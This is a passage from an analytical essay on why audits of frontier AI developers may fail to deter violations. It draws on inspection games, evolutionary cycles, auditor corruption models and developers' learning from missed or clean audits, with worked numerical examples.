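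Congestion gets worse when people have to review what automated monitoring flags. Jin and colleagues find that the rate of false alarms then matters as much as the intensity of detection, because each false alarm takes up reviewers' limited time. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article, makes the same argument about redesign. It distinguishes detecting a violation from recognising a new pattern of conduct, and argues that enforcement depends on how fast an agency learns the new patterns. Redesign may be easy for frontier developers, because they write much of the standard that their auditors apply. A developer caught skipping tests on an internal model could describe the next model as a research prototype outside its framework, and the auditor would have to work out whether that was true.

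In one simulation, changing what prompted the regulator to act reduced harm more than auditing a third more often. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn to operate at the edge of what the rules allow. Rules designed to resist gaming left a consumer harm score of 0.177 with an audit probability of 0.12. Increasing audit capacity alone raised the audit probability to 0.16 but left a score of 0.196. Most of the benefit of the gaming-resistant rules came from a guardrail tied to outcomes. Without it, the score rose to 0.197 with the audit probability unchanged, and regulators intervened about half as often. The firms and the harm are artificial, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about AI developers.

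## Why violations and auditing can rise and fall in cycles

The deterrence threshold of 0.4 audits per period assumes the regulator has committed to its audit rate. Without that commitment, the audit rate depends on how many violations the auditor expects to find, and the violation rate depends on how many audits the developer expects.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces it to the Cold War, when researchers were looking for ways to monitor arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In an early version by Melvin Dresher, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the inspections and violates at most once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises Dresher's version.

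The simplest version has a single period. The developer chooses whether to violate and the auditor chooses whether to audit, and neither sees the other's choice. The developer gains g by violating, but loses E on average if it violates and is audited. An audit costs the auditor c, and the auditor gains R on average from auditing a violator, perhaps in reputation or future work. With the numbers used so far, g is 20 and E is 0.5 × 100 = 50. For illustration, let c be 5 and R be 50.

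| | Auditor audits | Auditor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | Developer −30, auditor 45 | Developer 20, auditor 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer 0, auditor −5 | Developer 0, auditor 0 |

No fixed pair of choices by the auditor and the developer is stable. If the auditor is certain to audit, the developer does better by complying. But if the developer is then certain to comply, the auditor does better by skipping the audit to save money. Without an audit, the developer gains by violating, which makes auditing worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize.

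Let x be the audit rate and y the violation rate, the probability that the developer violates in a given period. Violating earns the developer g − xE on average and complying earns nothing, so the developer is indifferent when x = g/E = 0.4. Auditing earns the auditor yR − c on average, so the auditor is indifferent when y = c/R = 0.1. If violations were any rarer, the auditor would stop auditing. When both are indifferent, the audit rate equals the deterrence threshold, but the developer still violates in one period out of ten on average.

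The penalty does not appear in the formula for the violation rate, so doubling it to 200 raises E to 100 and lowers the audit rate to 0.2 but leaves the violation rate at 0.1. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the error Tsebelis had in mind, the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", as treating an opponent like a force of nature. A driver makes this error by treating the chance of being caught speeding as fixed, when it depends on how many people speed.

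The same reasoning applies to auditor integrity. If integrity is 0.8 and the developer pays nothing for the auditor's silence, E falls to 40 and the equilibrium audit rate rises to 0.5, but the violation rate stays at 10 per cent. It rises only if dishonesty also makes audits less valuable to the auditor. For example, if the auditor gets no credit for the findings it hides, R falls from 50 to 40 and the violation rate rises to 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5 per cent.

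### Replies to the penalty paradox

The paradox holds only when the penalty is large enough that a developer certain of being audited would comply. With a penalty of 30, E is 15, which is less than the gain of 20, so the developer violates in every period whatever the auditor does. Raising the penalty from 30 to 100 cuts the violation rate from 1 to 0.1, but raising it further has no effect. The paradox therefore doesn't justify Illinois's low cap on fines.

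It also disappears when the auditor can commit to a strategy. *Recursive Inspection Games* includes a version called inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy in advance and is bound by it. A higher penalty then lets the inspector audit less often and still deter all violations.

A further assumption is that the auditor's reward does not depend on the size of the penalty. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector keeps the fine, so a higher fine makes inspections more profitable and reduces both violations and inspections. If R in the example were the expected value of a 50% chance of collecting the penalty of 100, doubling the penalty would raise R from 50 to 100 and halve the violation rate to 0.05. But paying the auditor this way also encourages false reports.

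The cost of auditing may matter more for AI. In the simple game, every audit costs the same. Kolokoltsov and colleagues instead use a cost that rises faster as inspection becomes more intensive, which seems to fit an audit firm that has already hired the easily available experts. Suppose the last audit costs 12.5 times the audit rate, or 5 when the rate is 0.4. The equilibrium violation rate is again 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1. If the penalty doubles, the audit rate falls to 0.2, the last audit costs only 2.5, and a violation rate of 0.05 is enough to make it worthwhile. A higher penalty still reduces auditing, but it now reduces violations too.

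Kolokoltsov and colleagues also mention a reply by Pradiptyo, who rebuilt Tsebelis's game using evidence mainly from British studies. In the rebuilt game, harsher punishment still made enforcement less likely, and Pradiptyo suggested paying people with clean records instead. In the simple game, such a payment would have the same effect as a higher penalty. A bonus of 5 for complying reduces the net gain from a violation to 15, so the audit rate falls to 0.3 and the violation rate stays at 0.1.

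### How the cycle arises

At the equilibrium, x = 0.4 and y = 0.1, both sides are indifferent between their options, so neither has any particular reason to keep to those odds. Evolutionary models don't assume that everyone calculates the equilibrium. They describe many developers and auditors who occasionally compare their results with others' and copy whoever is doing better.

Now x is the share of auditors who audit and y is the share of developers who violate. The standard equations for this kind of imitation, called replicator dynamics, are

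dx/dt = x(1 − x)(yR − c)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(g − xE).

The last bracket in each equation is the advantage of auditing over not auditing, or of violating over complying. The larger this advantage, the faster the behaviour spreads. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) reflect that imitation requires both someone to copy and someone who has not yet copied them, so violating cannot spread by imitation if nobody violates.

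These equations never bring the two populations to rest unless they start there. To see why, consider the quantity

V = g ln x + (E − g) ln(1 − x) + c ln y + (R − c) ln(1 − y).

As x changes, V changes at the rate (g − xE)/(x(1 − x)) times dx/dt, which equals (g − xE)(yR − c). As y changes, V changes at the rate (c − yR)/(y(1 − y)) times dy/dt, which equals (c − yR)(g − xE). These two rates sum to zero, so V stays constant. V has a single peak, at x = g/E and y = c/R, and the points at any height below the peak form a closed curve around it, like a contour line around a hill. The audit rate and the violation rate therefore follow one of these curves and return to where they began.

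Suppose auditing has fallen to 0.2, half the threshold, while a tenth of developers are in violation. With g = 20, E = 50, c = 5 and R = 50, the path goes through the points below. The last column shows how many violations honest auditors would expose with a detection probability of 0.5.

| Point on the loop | Audit rate | Violation rate | Exposures per 100 developers per period |
|---|---|---|---|
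| Auditing at its lowest | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Violations at their highest | 0.40 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| Auditing at its highest | 0.63 | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| Violations at their lowest | 0.40 | 0.016 | 0.3 |

At an audit rate of 0.2, a violation gains a developer 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average, so violations spread. Auditors who check for violations now find more, and other auditors copy them. When the audit rate passes 0.4, the average gain becomes a loss and violations begin to fall, but auditing continues to grow because more than a tenth of developers are still in violation. By the time auditing peaks at 0.63, violations are falling fast. As they drop to 1.6 per cent, most audits find nothing, so auditors cut back and the audit rate returns to 0.2.

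Violations are above 10 per cent for a little over a third of the loop. During the rest of it, a regulator might reasonably conclude that the problem has been solved. A loop that starts further from the centre has a longer period of low violations and a higher peak. If auditing fell to 0.05 instead of 0.2, violations would later peak at 60 per cent.

Over a complete loop, the audit rate averages exactly 0.4 and the violation rate 0.1, the same as in the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari credit a 2002 evolutionary analysis by Luciano Andreozzi with finding the same oscillations and averages earlier. The penalty paradox therefore also holds in this model, but it would be harder to notice. Suppose auditors and developers are at rest at 0.4 and 0.1 when the legislature doubles the penalty. The threshold falls to 0.2, so developers can now expect to lose by violating, and violations drop below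 1 per cent. Auditors lose interest, and the audit rate falls to 0.07. Violations then climb to 36 per cent before auditing recovers. Anyone who measured the effect of the new penalty only in the first part of this loop would conclude that it had greatly reduced violations, although the average violation rate over the whole loop is unchanged.

The regulator can end the cycle by committing to an audit rate of 0.45 whatever auditors find. The second equation then becomes dy/dt = −2.5y(1 − y), and violations can only decline. The decline is slow because 0.45 is only just above the threshold. Violations take about one and a half times as long as the whole loop above to fall from their peak of 29 per cent to 1 per cent. At an audit rate of 0.6, they take a quarter of that time. A constant rate of 0.45 costs 2.25 per developer per period, slightly more than the average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 that auditors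 spend when they follow the cycle. But an auditor paid only for findings would lose money on every audit once violations had gone, so someone else has to pay for the audits.

### What makes the loops shrink or widen

Changing g, E, c or R moves the centre of the loops and alters their shape, but the paths remain closed. They also remain closed if auditors and developers learn at different speeds. However, nothing in the equations returns the two populations to a particular loop after a disturbance, and other small changes in how people learn can make the path spiral inwards or outwards.

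If a few auditors and developers occasionally try the other option at random, some auditing continues when violations are rare and some developers keep complying when they are common, so each swing is smaller than the last. Auditors who respond immediately to the current violation rate also dampen the swings if their costs rise with auditing intensity, as in the version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues. With a marginal cost of 12.5x, such an auditor sets x = 4y, and violations move towards 10 per cent without overshooting.

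Delay has the opposite effect and widens the cycles. In the equations, everyone adjusts continuously to current conditions, whereas an annual audit report describes last year. If auditors and developers instead adjust twelve times per loop, each time using the figures from the previous step, then near the equilibrium each loop is about four times as wide as the one before. Slow reporting could therefore turn a small lapse in auditing into a large one, even if everyone responds sensibly to the figures they have.

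Social norms can cause violations to rise and stay high instead of cycling. Kolokoltsov and colleagues assume that breaking the law feels worse when few other people do it. Their model can then have both a low-violation and a high-violation equilibrium under the same fine. If violations start at the low equilibrium, the authorities can lower the fine for some time with little effect, until violations suddenly jump. Restoring the old fine does not bring them back down, because the norm that supported compliance has gone.

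Chance also matters in a finite population. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy more successful peers and never experiment. Random fluctuations eventually leave everyone in such a population doing the same thing, and it stays that way. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was very large. Criminals who were caught quickly stopped committing crimes, while inspectors, whose rewards didn't depend on the size of the penalty, reacted slowly and were still inspecting when the last criminal gave up. Crime also died out when the penalty barely exceeded the gain from crime, and it was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

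Ishikawa and Fontanari present this as a resolution of the paradox and suggest that policy should aim for one of the two extremes. That goes further than the simulations justify. The result depends on nobody ever trying a behaviour that has died out, but a developer can think of a violation without seeing one. Their analysis of cases with very few inspectors per citizen offers a more useful warning. If crime starts out below the level that makes inspecting worthwhile, the inspectors all stop inspecting before the citizens have changed much. There is then no inspector left to copy, and crime spreads to everyone. Frontier AI auditing could begin the same way. If the first reports are clean, there may be little demand for thorough work, and no thorough auditors may be left when somebody needs one.

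Two groups have applied the inspection game to AI. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to trust AI systems, companies that decide whether to develop them safely, and regulators that decide whether to enforce the rules. If regulators gain nothing from enforcement, they never enforce. If they earn a reward for catching unsafe companies and users trust AI regardless, enforcement and unsafe development rise and fall in a cycle, each following the other. When all users trust AI, the equations are the two given above in different notation.

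Alalawi and colleagues then let users withhold their trust when regulators have a bad reputation. Regulators receive funding only when people use AI, so lax ones lose it. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, regulators gain by enforcing the rules even when every company complies, and the cycle stops. With an enforcement cost of 5, withholding trust does not stop the cycle. The approach also requires users to know which regulators do their job, which is hard when the public sees only redacted audit reports. But the income that rewards regulators need not depend on users. The cycle exists because regulators gain from auditing only when there are violations to find, so any income that rewards careful auditing when violations are rare would weaken it.

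*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same game in AI training. One model solves programming problems, and another decides whether to flag the answers as wrong. Heavier penalties for wrong answers make the solver more careful, which leaves the auditing model less to gain from checking. As they learn, the two models do not generally converge to the mixed equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the rewards during training, and report up to 52 per cent fewer hallucinations on programming tests. A regulator could in principle also raise the reward for findings as violations become rarer, but it would need to know that auditors had not simply stopped finding them.

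### When auditors can take bribes

The auditors in the models so far may be idle, but they are honest. If auditors can take bribes, their integrity can also fall, and it may not recover.

Suppose the audit rate is fixed at one per period, so only integrity and violations can change. Integrity is now the share of auditors who are honest. A dishonest auditor who finds a violation takes a bribe of 30, while an honest one reports it and earns nothing extra. Dishonest auditors therefore earn more whenever there are violations, and others copy them. Violating is unprofitable when integrity is above one seventh, because the expected cost of an audit then exceeds 20. As a result, integrity falls while developers violate, and violations fall while integrity is above one seventh.

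The outcome depends on the starting levels of violations and integrity. If a tenth of developers are in violation at first, integrity must start above about 0.27 for violations to die out before it falls below one seventh. If half are, it must start above 0.51. Otherwise violations grow again, and both populations end up entirely corrupt. This version has no cycle because honesty never becomes more profitable than bribery.

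Studies of corruption often find this kind of dependence on history. *Games of corruption* (Lee, Sigmund and colleagues, 2015) models illegal logging, with harvesters who cut trees legally or illegally and enforcers who are honest or corrupt. Without experimentation, the model has two sets of stable outcomes. In one, harvesters break the rules and few enforcers are honest, and in the other, harvesters obey and many enforcers are honest, so a country can remain in either state under the same laws.

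*The dynamics of corruption under an optional external supervision service* (Zhou, Belloum and colleagues, 2023) adds an outside supervisor who can expose a corrupt enforcer. Participants in a market deal with each other in pairs, and each pair has an enforcer who is supposed to fine cheats. Cheats offer a bribe, and corrupt enforcers accept it. An honest participant can either trust the enforcer or pay for outside supervision, which always reveals a bribe. The corrupt enforcer must then return the fees and compensation due to the participant and pay for the supervision. The model assumes that outside supervisors cannot be bribed, because there are many of them and the cheat does not know which one the other participant has hired.

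With the values that Zhou and colleagues chose, a trusting and honest market is stable if more than a sixth of enforcers are honest. With a smaller share, all the enforcers become corrupt and the participants' behavior cycles. Cheats prosper among people who trust the enforcer, which makes outside supervision worth buying. The supervised participants then drive the cheats out. Once supervision seems a waste of money, people stop paying for it and the cheats return. The enforcers remain corrupt throughout, so a fall in violations would not be a sign that they had reformed.

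Experimentation can change these outcomes. When enforcers experiment more often than participants, about half the enforcers end up honest and almost nobody cheats. When participants experiment more, some cheating persists, and the resulting bribes keep enforcers corrupt. In one such case, only 4 per cent of enforcers were honest and 7 per cent of participants cheated. The even split in the first case arises because honest and corrupt enforcers earn the same once cheating has stopped, so they switch between the two at random. Many of those enforcers would take a bribe if anyone offered one.

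Zhou and colleagues compare their result with the logging model, where the decisive factor is whether corrupt enforcers experiment more than honest ones. The two models differ on whose experiments matter, so neither is a safe basis for advice about AI auditors. Zhou and colleagues also find that a higher price for supervision increased the average share of honest enforcers in large markets, so cheaper supervision is not always better. This happens because corrupt enforcers who are found out must pay that price, and the finding may not hold in markets without such a rule.

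Other models of corrupt enforcement can produce either cycles or lasting honesty. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) studies people who can contribute to a common good, exploit it or punish those who exploit it. Exploiters may offer bribes, and punishers may take them. The three strategies can then replace each other in turn, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012), small payments from cooperators to punishers undermine a corrupt society, and the honest society that replaces it is very stable.

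Audits themselves can also make corruption rise and fall. Neumann and Seifried (2024), in *Finite State Mean Field Games with Common Shocks*, model a very large number of agents who choose how much effort to put into becoming honest or corrupt. Corrupt agents earn 10 and honest ones 5, and corruption spreads by contact. Audits occur at random times, and each one catches every corrupt agent at once and moves them to a penalised state in which they earn nothing. Corruption then grows back until the next audit. More frequent audits lower the average share of corrupt agents and raise that of honest ones.

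Frequent audits reduce corruption partly by removing corrupt agents, since a penalised agent stays penalised for an average of two time units, the whole length of the simulation. They also work through peer pressure, because corrupt agents run a greater risk of detection when few others are corrupt. In the model, audits never fail and nobody can bribe the auditors. Neumann and Seifried thus show what frequent random audits could achieve with perfect auditors, and their result does not carry over to the bribery models above.

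### Have such cycles been observed?

Researchers who build these models often point out that crime comes back. Perc, Donnay and Helbing (2013), in *Understanding Recurrent Crime as System-Immanent Collective Behavior*, argue that the usual theory, that strong enough punishment prevents crime, does not explain this well. They simulate criminals, inspectors and ordinary people who interact with their neighbours. Each group in turn gives way to another, especially when the temptation to commit crime or the cost of inspection is low or moderate. Beyond certain critical values, the cycles stop. Perc and Szolnoki (2015), in *A double-edged sword*, explain that ordinary people benefit from other people's efforts to punish crime without contributing, and so become the biggest obstacle to reducing it.

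Repeated rises and falls in crime are weak evidence for the mechanism, because crime also varies with employment, prices and politics. The inspection game predicts, more specifically, that auditing lags violations by roughly a quarter of a cycle. Testing this would require a long record of both violations and auditing.

Records of violations are a poor substitute, since they include only what auditors found. In the loop above, the true violation rate is 10 per cent when auditing is at its lowest and at its highest, yet auditors expose three times as many violations at the high point. Anyone comparing the official figures at those two points would wrongly conclude that conduct had worsened. Dishonest auditors would distort the figures further. Frontier AI has no such record yet, and the annual audits in Illinois will take many years to produce one.

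### Can a population model describe a handful of developers?

The equations treat x and y as smooth quantities, which makes sense for thousands of taxpayers, but only six companies signed the White House accord. If each is in violation 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, there are no violators a little over half the time, and each additional violator raises the violation rate by 17 percentage points. In the wider loop described earlier, where violations peak at 60 per cent, the rate also falls to about one in 6,700, which for six developers means no violators.

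The evolutionary game's reliance on imitation is also a problem. Developers can read each other's published safety frameworks, but they can't easily copy a secret violation or find out how much it earned. They are also unlikely to drift towards whatever worked last year without thinking ahead, because they have lawyers who can read a statute and work out how often audits will happen. For companies that plan this way, the original inspection game is probably a better guide than its evolutionary version, though commitment is the remedy in both.

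The population model fits better if the population consists of decisions inside a company. Many teams decide many times a year whether to finish a test before a deadline or report a minor incident, and people copy colleagues who cut corners without being caught. Here x would be the share of commitments that the auditor checks thoroughly. Violations could then cycle within a single developer, even though auditors visit it every year.

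The simulations of small markets by Zhou and colleagues come closest to a direct answer. With 1,000 participants, both participants and enforcers always cycled. With 100, the outcome depended on how much they experimented and on the price of supervision. With ten participants and five enforcers, the enforcers always settled into a stable state, but which one depended partly on chance. When enforcers experimented more than participants and supervision was cheap, at least half the enforcers ended up honest in 72 per cent of runs. At the highest price, that figure fell to 38 per cent. When participants experimented more, all the enforcers ended up corrupt in at least 95 per cent of runs. If frontier AI auditing resembles any of these markets, it resembles the smallest. The main risk there is a lasting bad outcome, and the habits of the first few auditors could strongly influence which outcome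 occurs.

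## How deterrence fades when audits are missed or find nothing

A developer with a new auditor does not know how often the auditor can really visit or how good it is at finding violations. The developer learns both from experience, and what it learns can weaken deterrence even if the auditor never changes. The population models leave out this learning because developers in them respond to the actual audit rate.

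### What a missed audit reveals

Suppose an able auditor visits at random times, four times a year on average. A constrained auditor, short of staff or access, averages only one visit a year. The developer initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its auditor is constrained.

The probability of no visit in six months is e<sup>−2</sup> = 0.135 for an able auditor and e<sup>−0.5</sup> = 0.607 for a constrained one. If nobody has come after six months, the probability that the auditor is constrained is therefore

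0.2 × 0.607 ÷ (0.2 × 0.607 + 0.8 × 0.135) = 0.53.

| Months without a visit | Chance the auditor is constrained | Expected visits per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 35% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 53% | 2.4 |
| 9 | 70% | 1.9 |
| 12 | 83% | 1.5 |

If a period in the earlier examples lasts a quarter, the deterrence threshold of 0.4 audits per period is 1.6 a year. The able auditor's rate is well above this threshold and the constrained auditor's is below it. The developer complies at first, but after about eleven months without an audit it expects fewer than 1.6 a year and gains more by violating than by complying. About one developer in ten would wait that long for its first audit. In a fifth of those cases, the auditor is able and just happens not to have audited yet.

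Doubts about the auditor's honesty make this moment come sooner. If the auditor reports only four in five of its findings and its silence costs nothing, the threshold rises to two visits a year, and the moment comes after about eight months without a visit.

### The capacity trap

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov 2025, current version September 2026) models this kind of inference as a game in which the inspector can respond. In each period, a firm decides whether to comply and an inspector tries to audit it. A constrained inspector succeeds with a fixed low probability, q. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, and even with low effort it audits more often than a constrained one. The firm either always complies or strategically violates when it benefits from doing so. Each side knows only its own type. Both see whether an audit took place, and a finding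 ends the relationship, for example because the firm loses a contract.

Let x be the probability that a functioning inspector audits in a given period. After a missed audit, the firm's odds that the inspector is constrained change by a factor of (1 − q)/(1 − x). This factor is above one because x is greater than q at either level of effort, so every missed audit makes the firm think the inspector is more likely to be constrained. A missed audit doesn't change the inspector's opinion of the firm, because an audit is equally likely to be missed whether or not the firm complied.

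After enough missed audits, the firm expects so few future audits that it would gain from violating even if a functioning inspector made its greatest effort. All strategic firms then violate. Frequent violations make an audit more valuable to a functioning inspector, so it does make its greatest effort. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. Greater willingness to audit can't restore deterrence, because the inspector is already doing all it can and the firm sees only whether audits happen. Violations return here even though neither type of inspector has cut back or become less capable, unlike in the population cycles, where they return because auditors who find nothing cut back.

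Lukyanov gives a two-period example with an extreme gap in capacity. A constrained inspector audits with probability 0.02, and a functioning one making high effort audits with probability 0.98. The firm initially believes the inspector is constrained with probability 0.72. One missed audit raises this to 0.89, so the probability of an audit in the second period is 0.13, even with high effort from a functioning inspector. The probability of an undetected violation in the second period is then 0.83, compared with 0.12 after a clean audit.

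The size of the gap matters because, for a given average audit rate, the expected rate falls after a missed audit in proportion to the variance of the possible rates. Lukyanov therefore compares systems with the same average but different extremes. In the example above, suppose a regulator lends staff to constrained auditors so that they manage 2 visits a year, while able auditors drop from 4 to 3.75, keeping the average at 3.4. After six months without a visit, the developer still expects 3.1 visits a year instead of 2.4, and its estimate can never fall below 2, which is above the threshold of 1.6. The two systems may not cost the same, since helping a struggling auditor may be expensive.

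### Why a clean audit interrupts the process

A visit is more likely to come from an able auditor than from a constrained one, so each visit lowers the chance that the auditor is constrained. In the example where an able auditor makes four visits for every one by a constrained auditor, each visit divides the odds of a constrained auditor by four. After six months of silence, a single visit cuts the chance from 53 to 22 per cent, close to its starting level. A first visit after eleven months cuts it only from 80 to 50 per cent, and another five and a half months of silence then make violating profitable again.

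In Lukyanov's model, a clean audit also makes the inspector think it more likely that the firm always complies, which gives the inspector less reason to make an effort. Further silence can reverse what the firm has learned about the inspector's capacity, but not what the inspector has learned about the firm, so the conditions that guarantee the trap may never hold again. The firm may still not comply, because the model doesn't determine either side's behaviour outside those conditions.

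The theorem describes what happens after a specified run of missed audits, but it does not show that such a run is likely. In one example, constrained inspectors audit 2 per cent of the time and functioning ones 20 to 80 per cent. If both sides value the next period's payoff at 90 per cent of this period's, the version of the proof for patient players requires 575 missed audits in a row. At 99 per cent, it requires 9,892. Runs of this length guarantee the trap, but it could begin much sooner, and the numbers are not useful for setting an audit schedule.

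Two of the model's assumptions also fit frontier AI poorly. In the model, a finding ends the relationship, whereas under the Illinois act a developer would pay a fine and face another audit the next year. Lukyanov also assumes that inspectors always report what they find, so the firm is uncertain about their capacity but not their honesty.

### When audits take place and find nothing

A developer that commits a violation and then receives a clean report may conclude that its auditor is incompetent. This encourages further violations, just as learning that the auditor is dishonest does.

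*Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2022) models a manager who manipulates earnings under a monitor of uncertain quality. Each fraud that the monitor misses lowers the manager's opinion of the monitor, so the frauds grow steeply over time. This would produce an unusually large number of extreme frauds among those eventually detected, and the paper finds this pattern in data on misstated accounts. The pattern alone is weak evidence that managers learn from missed frauds, because enormous differences in company size could also produce it, but the paper reports further tests that support the learning explanation.

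They also find that stronger detection can increase fraud, because the manager identifies an ineffective monitor sooner. Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of auditors can find violations and the rest never do. If able auditors detect a violation with probability 0.5, a developer that has escaped one audit faces a 0.33 chance of detection at the next audit by the same auditor. If able auditors detect it with probability 0.9, that chance is only 0.26, because an auditor who missed the violation once is probably one who never finds violations. Better tools still raise the chance of detection at the first audit from 0.4 to 0.72. But violators who escape that audit have more reason to continue, so a regulator that gives able auditors better tools should also replace or improve the ineffective ones.

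Detecting nothing can discourage the auditor too. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2020), in *Monitoring with Career Concerns*, study a monitor who must keep investing to remain able to detect manipulation. Neither the monitor nor the agent knows whether the monitor still has that ability. When the monitor's reputation is high, the agent does not manipulate, so there is nothing to detect and the monitor stops investing. At a middling reputation, the agent starts to manipulate, and the monitor invests because a detection would bring a reward. If the monitor detects nothing, both conclude that it is probably ineffective, and it eventually gives up. In Lukyanov's trap, by contrast, a functioning inspector knows its own capacity and keeps trying.

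With the numbers used so far and one audit per period, a developer that ignores the future will violate once the probability that its auditor is able falls below 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 0.4. Suppose the probability starts at 0.8, and an able auditor that stops investing keeps its skills for ten periods on average. Seven uneventful periods then bring the probability down to 0.4. The probability could fall quickly for an auditor of AI developers, because tests built for last year's models may not work on this year's.

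A developer that looks ahead has a further reason to violate, because an undetected violation brings the auditor closer to giving up. Marinovic and Szydlowski find that replacing the monitor before it gives up reduces manipulation. Having one monitor oversee several agents also helps if it can punish each separately, because each agent would rather let another test the monitor. A shared auditor might therefore deter the six developers in the White House accord slightly better, provided they could see how each other's violations turned out.

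A regulator can also draw the wrong conclusion from a clean record and send its auditors elsewhere. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, the risk of violations changes unseen, and the monitor learns about it only by checking. A monitor that uses past findings only to minimise its current losses stops checking when the risk seems low, so it misses the next rise. In the long run, it does no better than a monitor that ignores its data. The best policy in the model keeps some monitoring in place when a shortsighted monitor would stop.

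Even regular audits with accurate reports can become uninformative. In *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026) study an administrator who advances money to an agency for public projects. The agency may be committed to carrying out the projects or willing to pocket the money. The administrator refuses to fund agencies with poor reputations. If an agency has a middling reputation, the administrator puts every advance under an audit programme that inspects some of the projects. The first inspection either finds that the agency pocketed money, which ends the funding, or improves its reputation enough that the administrator uses the programme only some of the time.

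From then on, a dishonest agency carries out the projects under the programme and steals all other advances, because it learns whether the programme applies before deciding what to do with the money. If it values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's and the programme inspects half the projects it covers, 22 per cent of advances in the model fall outside the programme. The agency steals all of these, yet every audit report is clean and accurate. Inspecting 90 per cent of covered projects would reduce the share to 12 per cent, while cheaper auditing alone would leave it unchanged. A developer that knew which of its AI models the auditor would examine could similarly follow the rules for those and break them for the rest.

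### After a violation comes to light

Exposing a violation strengthens deterrence, but only for a time. Paper mills have polluted less after the US Environmental Protection Agency fined other mills nearby, and drink driving has stayed lower after police crackdowns ended. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman called this lingering effect "residual deterrence" and its gradual fading "deterrence decay".

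*Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) attributes both the drop in offending after a conviction and its later return to the cost of starting inspections, such as hiring specialists and studying a new industry. In the paper's main model, firms see only convictions. A conviction shows them that the regulator is active, and it will probably stay active for a while because stopping and restarting would be expensive, so firms offend less. As time passes without another conviction, they become less sure that anyone is still inspecting, and offending returns to its usual level. Offending is then common enough that the prospect of a conviction justifies the regulator's cost of starting again.

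The earlier inspection game shows the size of this effect. An audit costs 5 and catching a violator is worth 50 on average, so developers violate 10 per cent of the time in equilibrium. A start-up cost of 10 for an auditor that was idle in the previous period raises the cost of its next audit to 15. In a single period, developers who know the auditor was idle then violate 30 per cent of the time, because the audit is not worth starting at any lower rate. If they know it was active, they still violate 10 per cent of the time.

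A higher start-up cost makes residual deterrence last longer, but offending then returns to a higher level. Dilmé and Garrett find that a higher start-up cost increases offending overall when inspections are frequent. A long period of low offending after a successful case may therefore mean that the regulator is slow to act rather than especially effective.

Offenders might instead overreact to recent news. Dilmé and Garrett note that if only perceptions change after a conviction, further convictions should become rarer, whereas a real increase in inspections can make them more frequent. They cite a police crackdown in the Georgetown area of Washington. Arrests and fines rose sharply for six months, which shows that the risk really had risen, and crime fell modestly. But residents still thought the risk was higher at least a month after the crackdown ended, which either imperfect information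 or a psychological bias could explain.

### Three readings of "no findings"

An empty list of violations, like a single clean report, can reflect compliance, auditors' inability to find violations, or concealment. It is weak evidence of compliance in established fields too. Dyck and colleagues estimated the probability that corporate fraud comes to light by comparing former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, with other companies. Their best estimate, which they regard as an upper bound, is 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

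A log of every audit that took place, including those that found nothing, helps to separate these explanations. Suppose 60 per cent of auditors are able and honest, 20 per cent are honest but constrained, and 20 per cent are able but hide every finding. On average, able auditors visit four times a year and constrained auditors visit once. Each audit has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation if there is one. The regulator initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer is in violation all year.

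| What the regulator knows after a year | Developer in violation | Auditor constrained | Auditor hides findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (starting estimate) | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| No findings, number of audits unknown | 15% | 21% | 24% |
| No audits held | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Four audits held, no findings | 11% | 2% | 31% |

Without the log, the regulator would halve its estimate of the chance of a violation even if nobody had visited all year. With the log, the regulator would see that the auditor hadn't visited and that it had therefore learned nothing about the developer. It could also send a replacement auditor after six months without a logged visit, well before the eleven months at which the developer starts to gain from violating in the first example.

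The log is much less useful for detecting concealment. After four clean audits, the chance of a violation falls to 11 per cent, but the chance that the auditor hides findings rises from 20 to 31 per cent. If the regulator could rule out concealment, the chance of a violation would be below 3 per cent. To tell honest clean reports from dishonest ones, the regulator needs more than the log, such as a recheck by a second auditor.

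An auditor's temptation to conceal findings can also grow with time. In Marinovic and Szydlowski's model, monitors start to accept bribes after a long time without detecting anything. Marinovic and Szydlowski also describe earlier work by Corona and Randhawa in which a dishonest monitor hides a finding because reporting it would reveal that the monitor had missed manipulation before. An auditor that discovered a two-year-old violation at an AI developer would have the same motive if it had approved the developer's conduct a year before the discovery.

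A useful log would record which audits were planned and which were held, the commitments each one covered, and any access the developer refused. The reports that Illinois requires will provide part of this, because a missing report will reveal a missed audit. But a published summary may not show that the auditor left half of the developer's commitments unchecked. The White House accord sets no schedule for repeat audits, so nobody could say that one had been missed.

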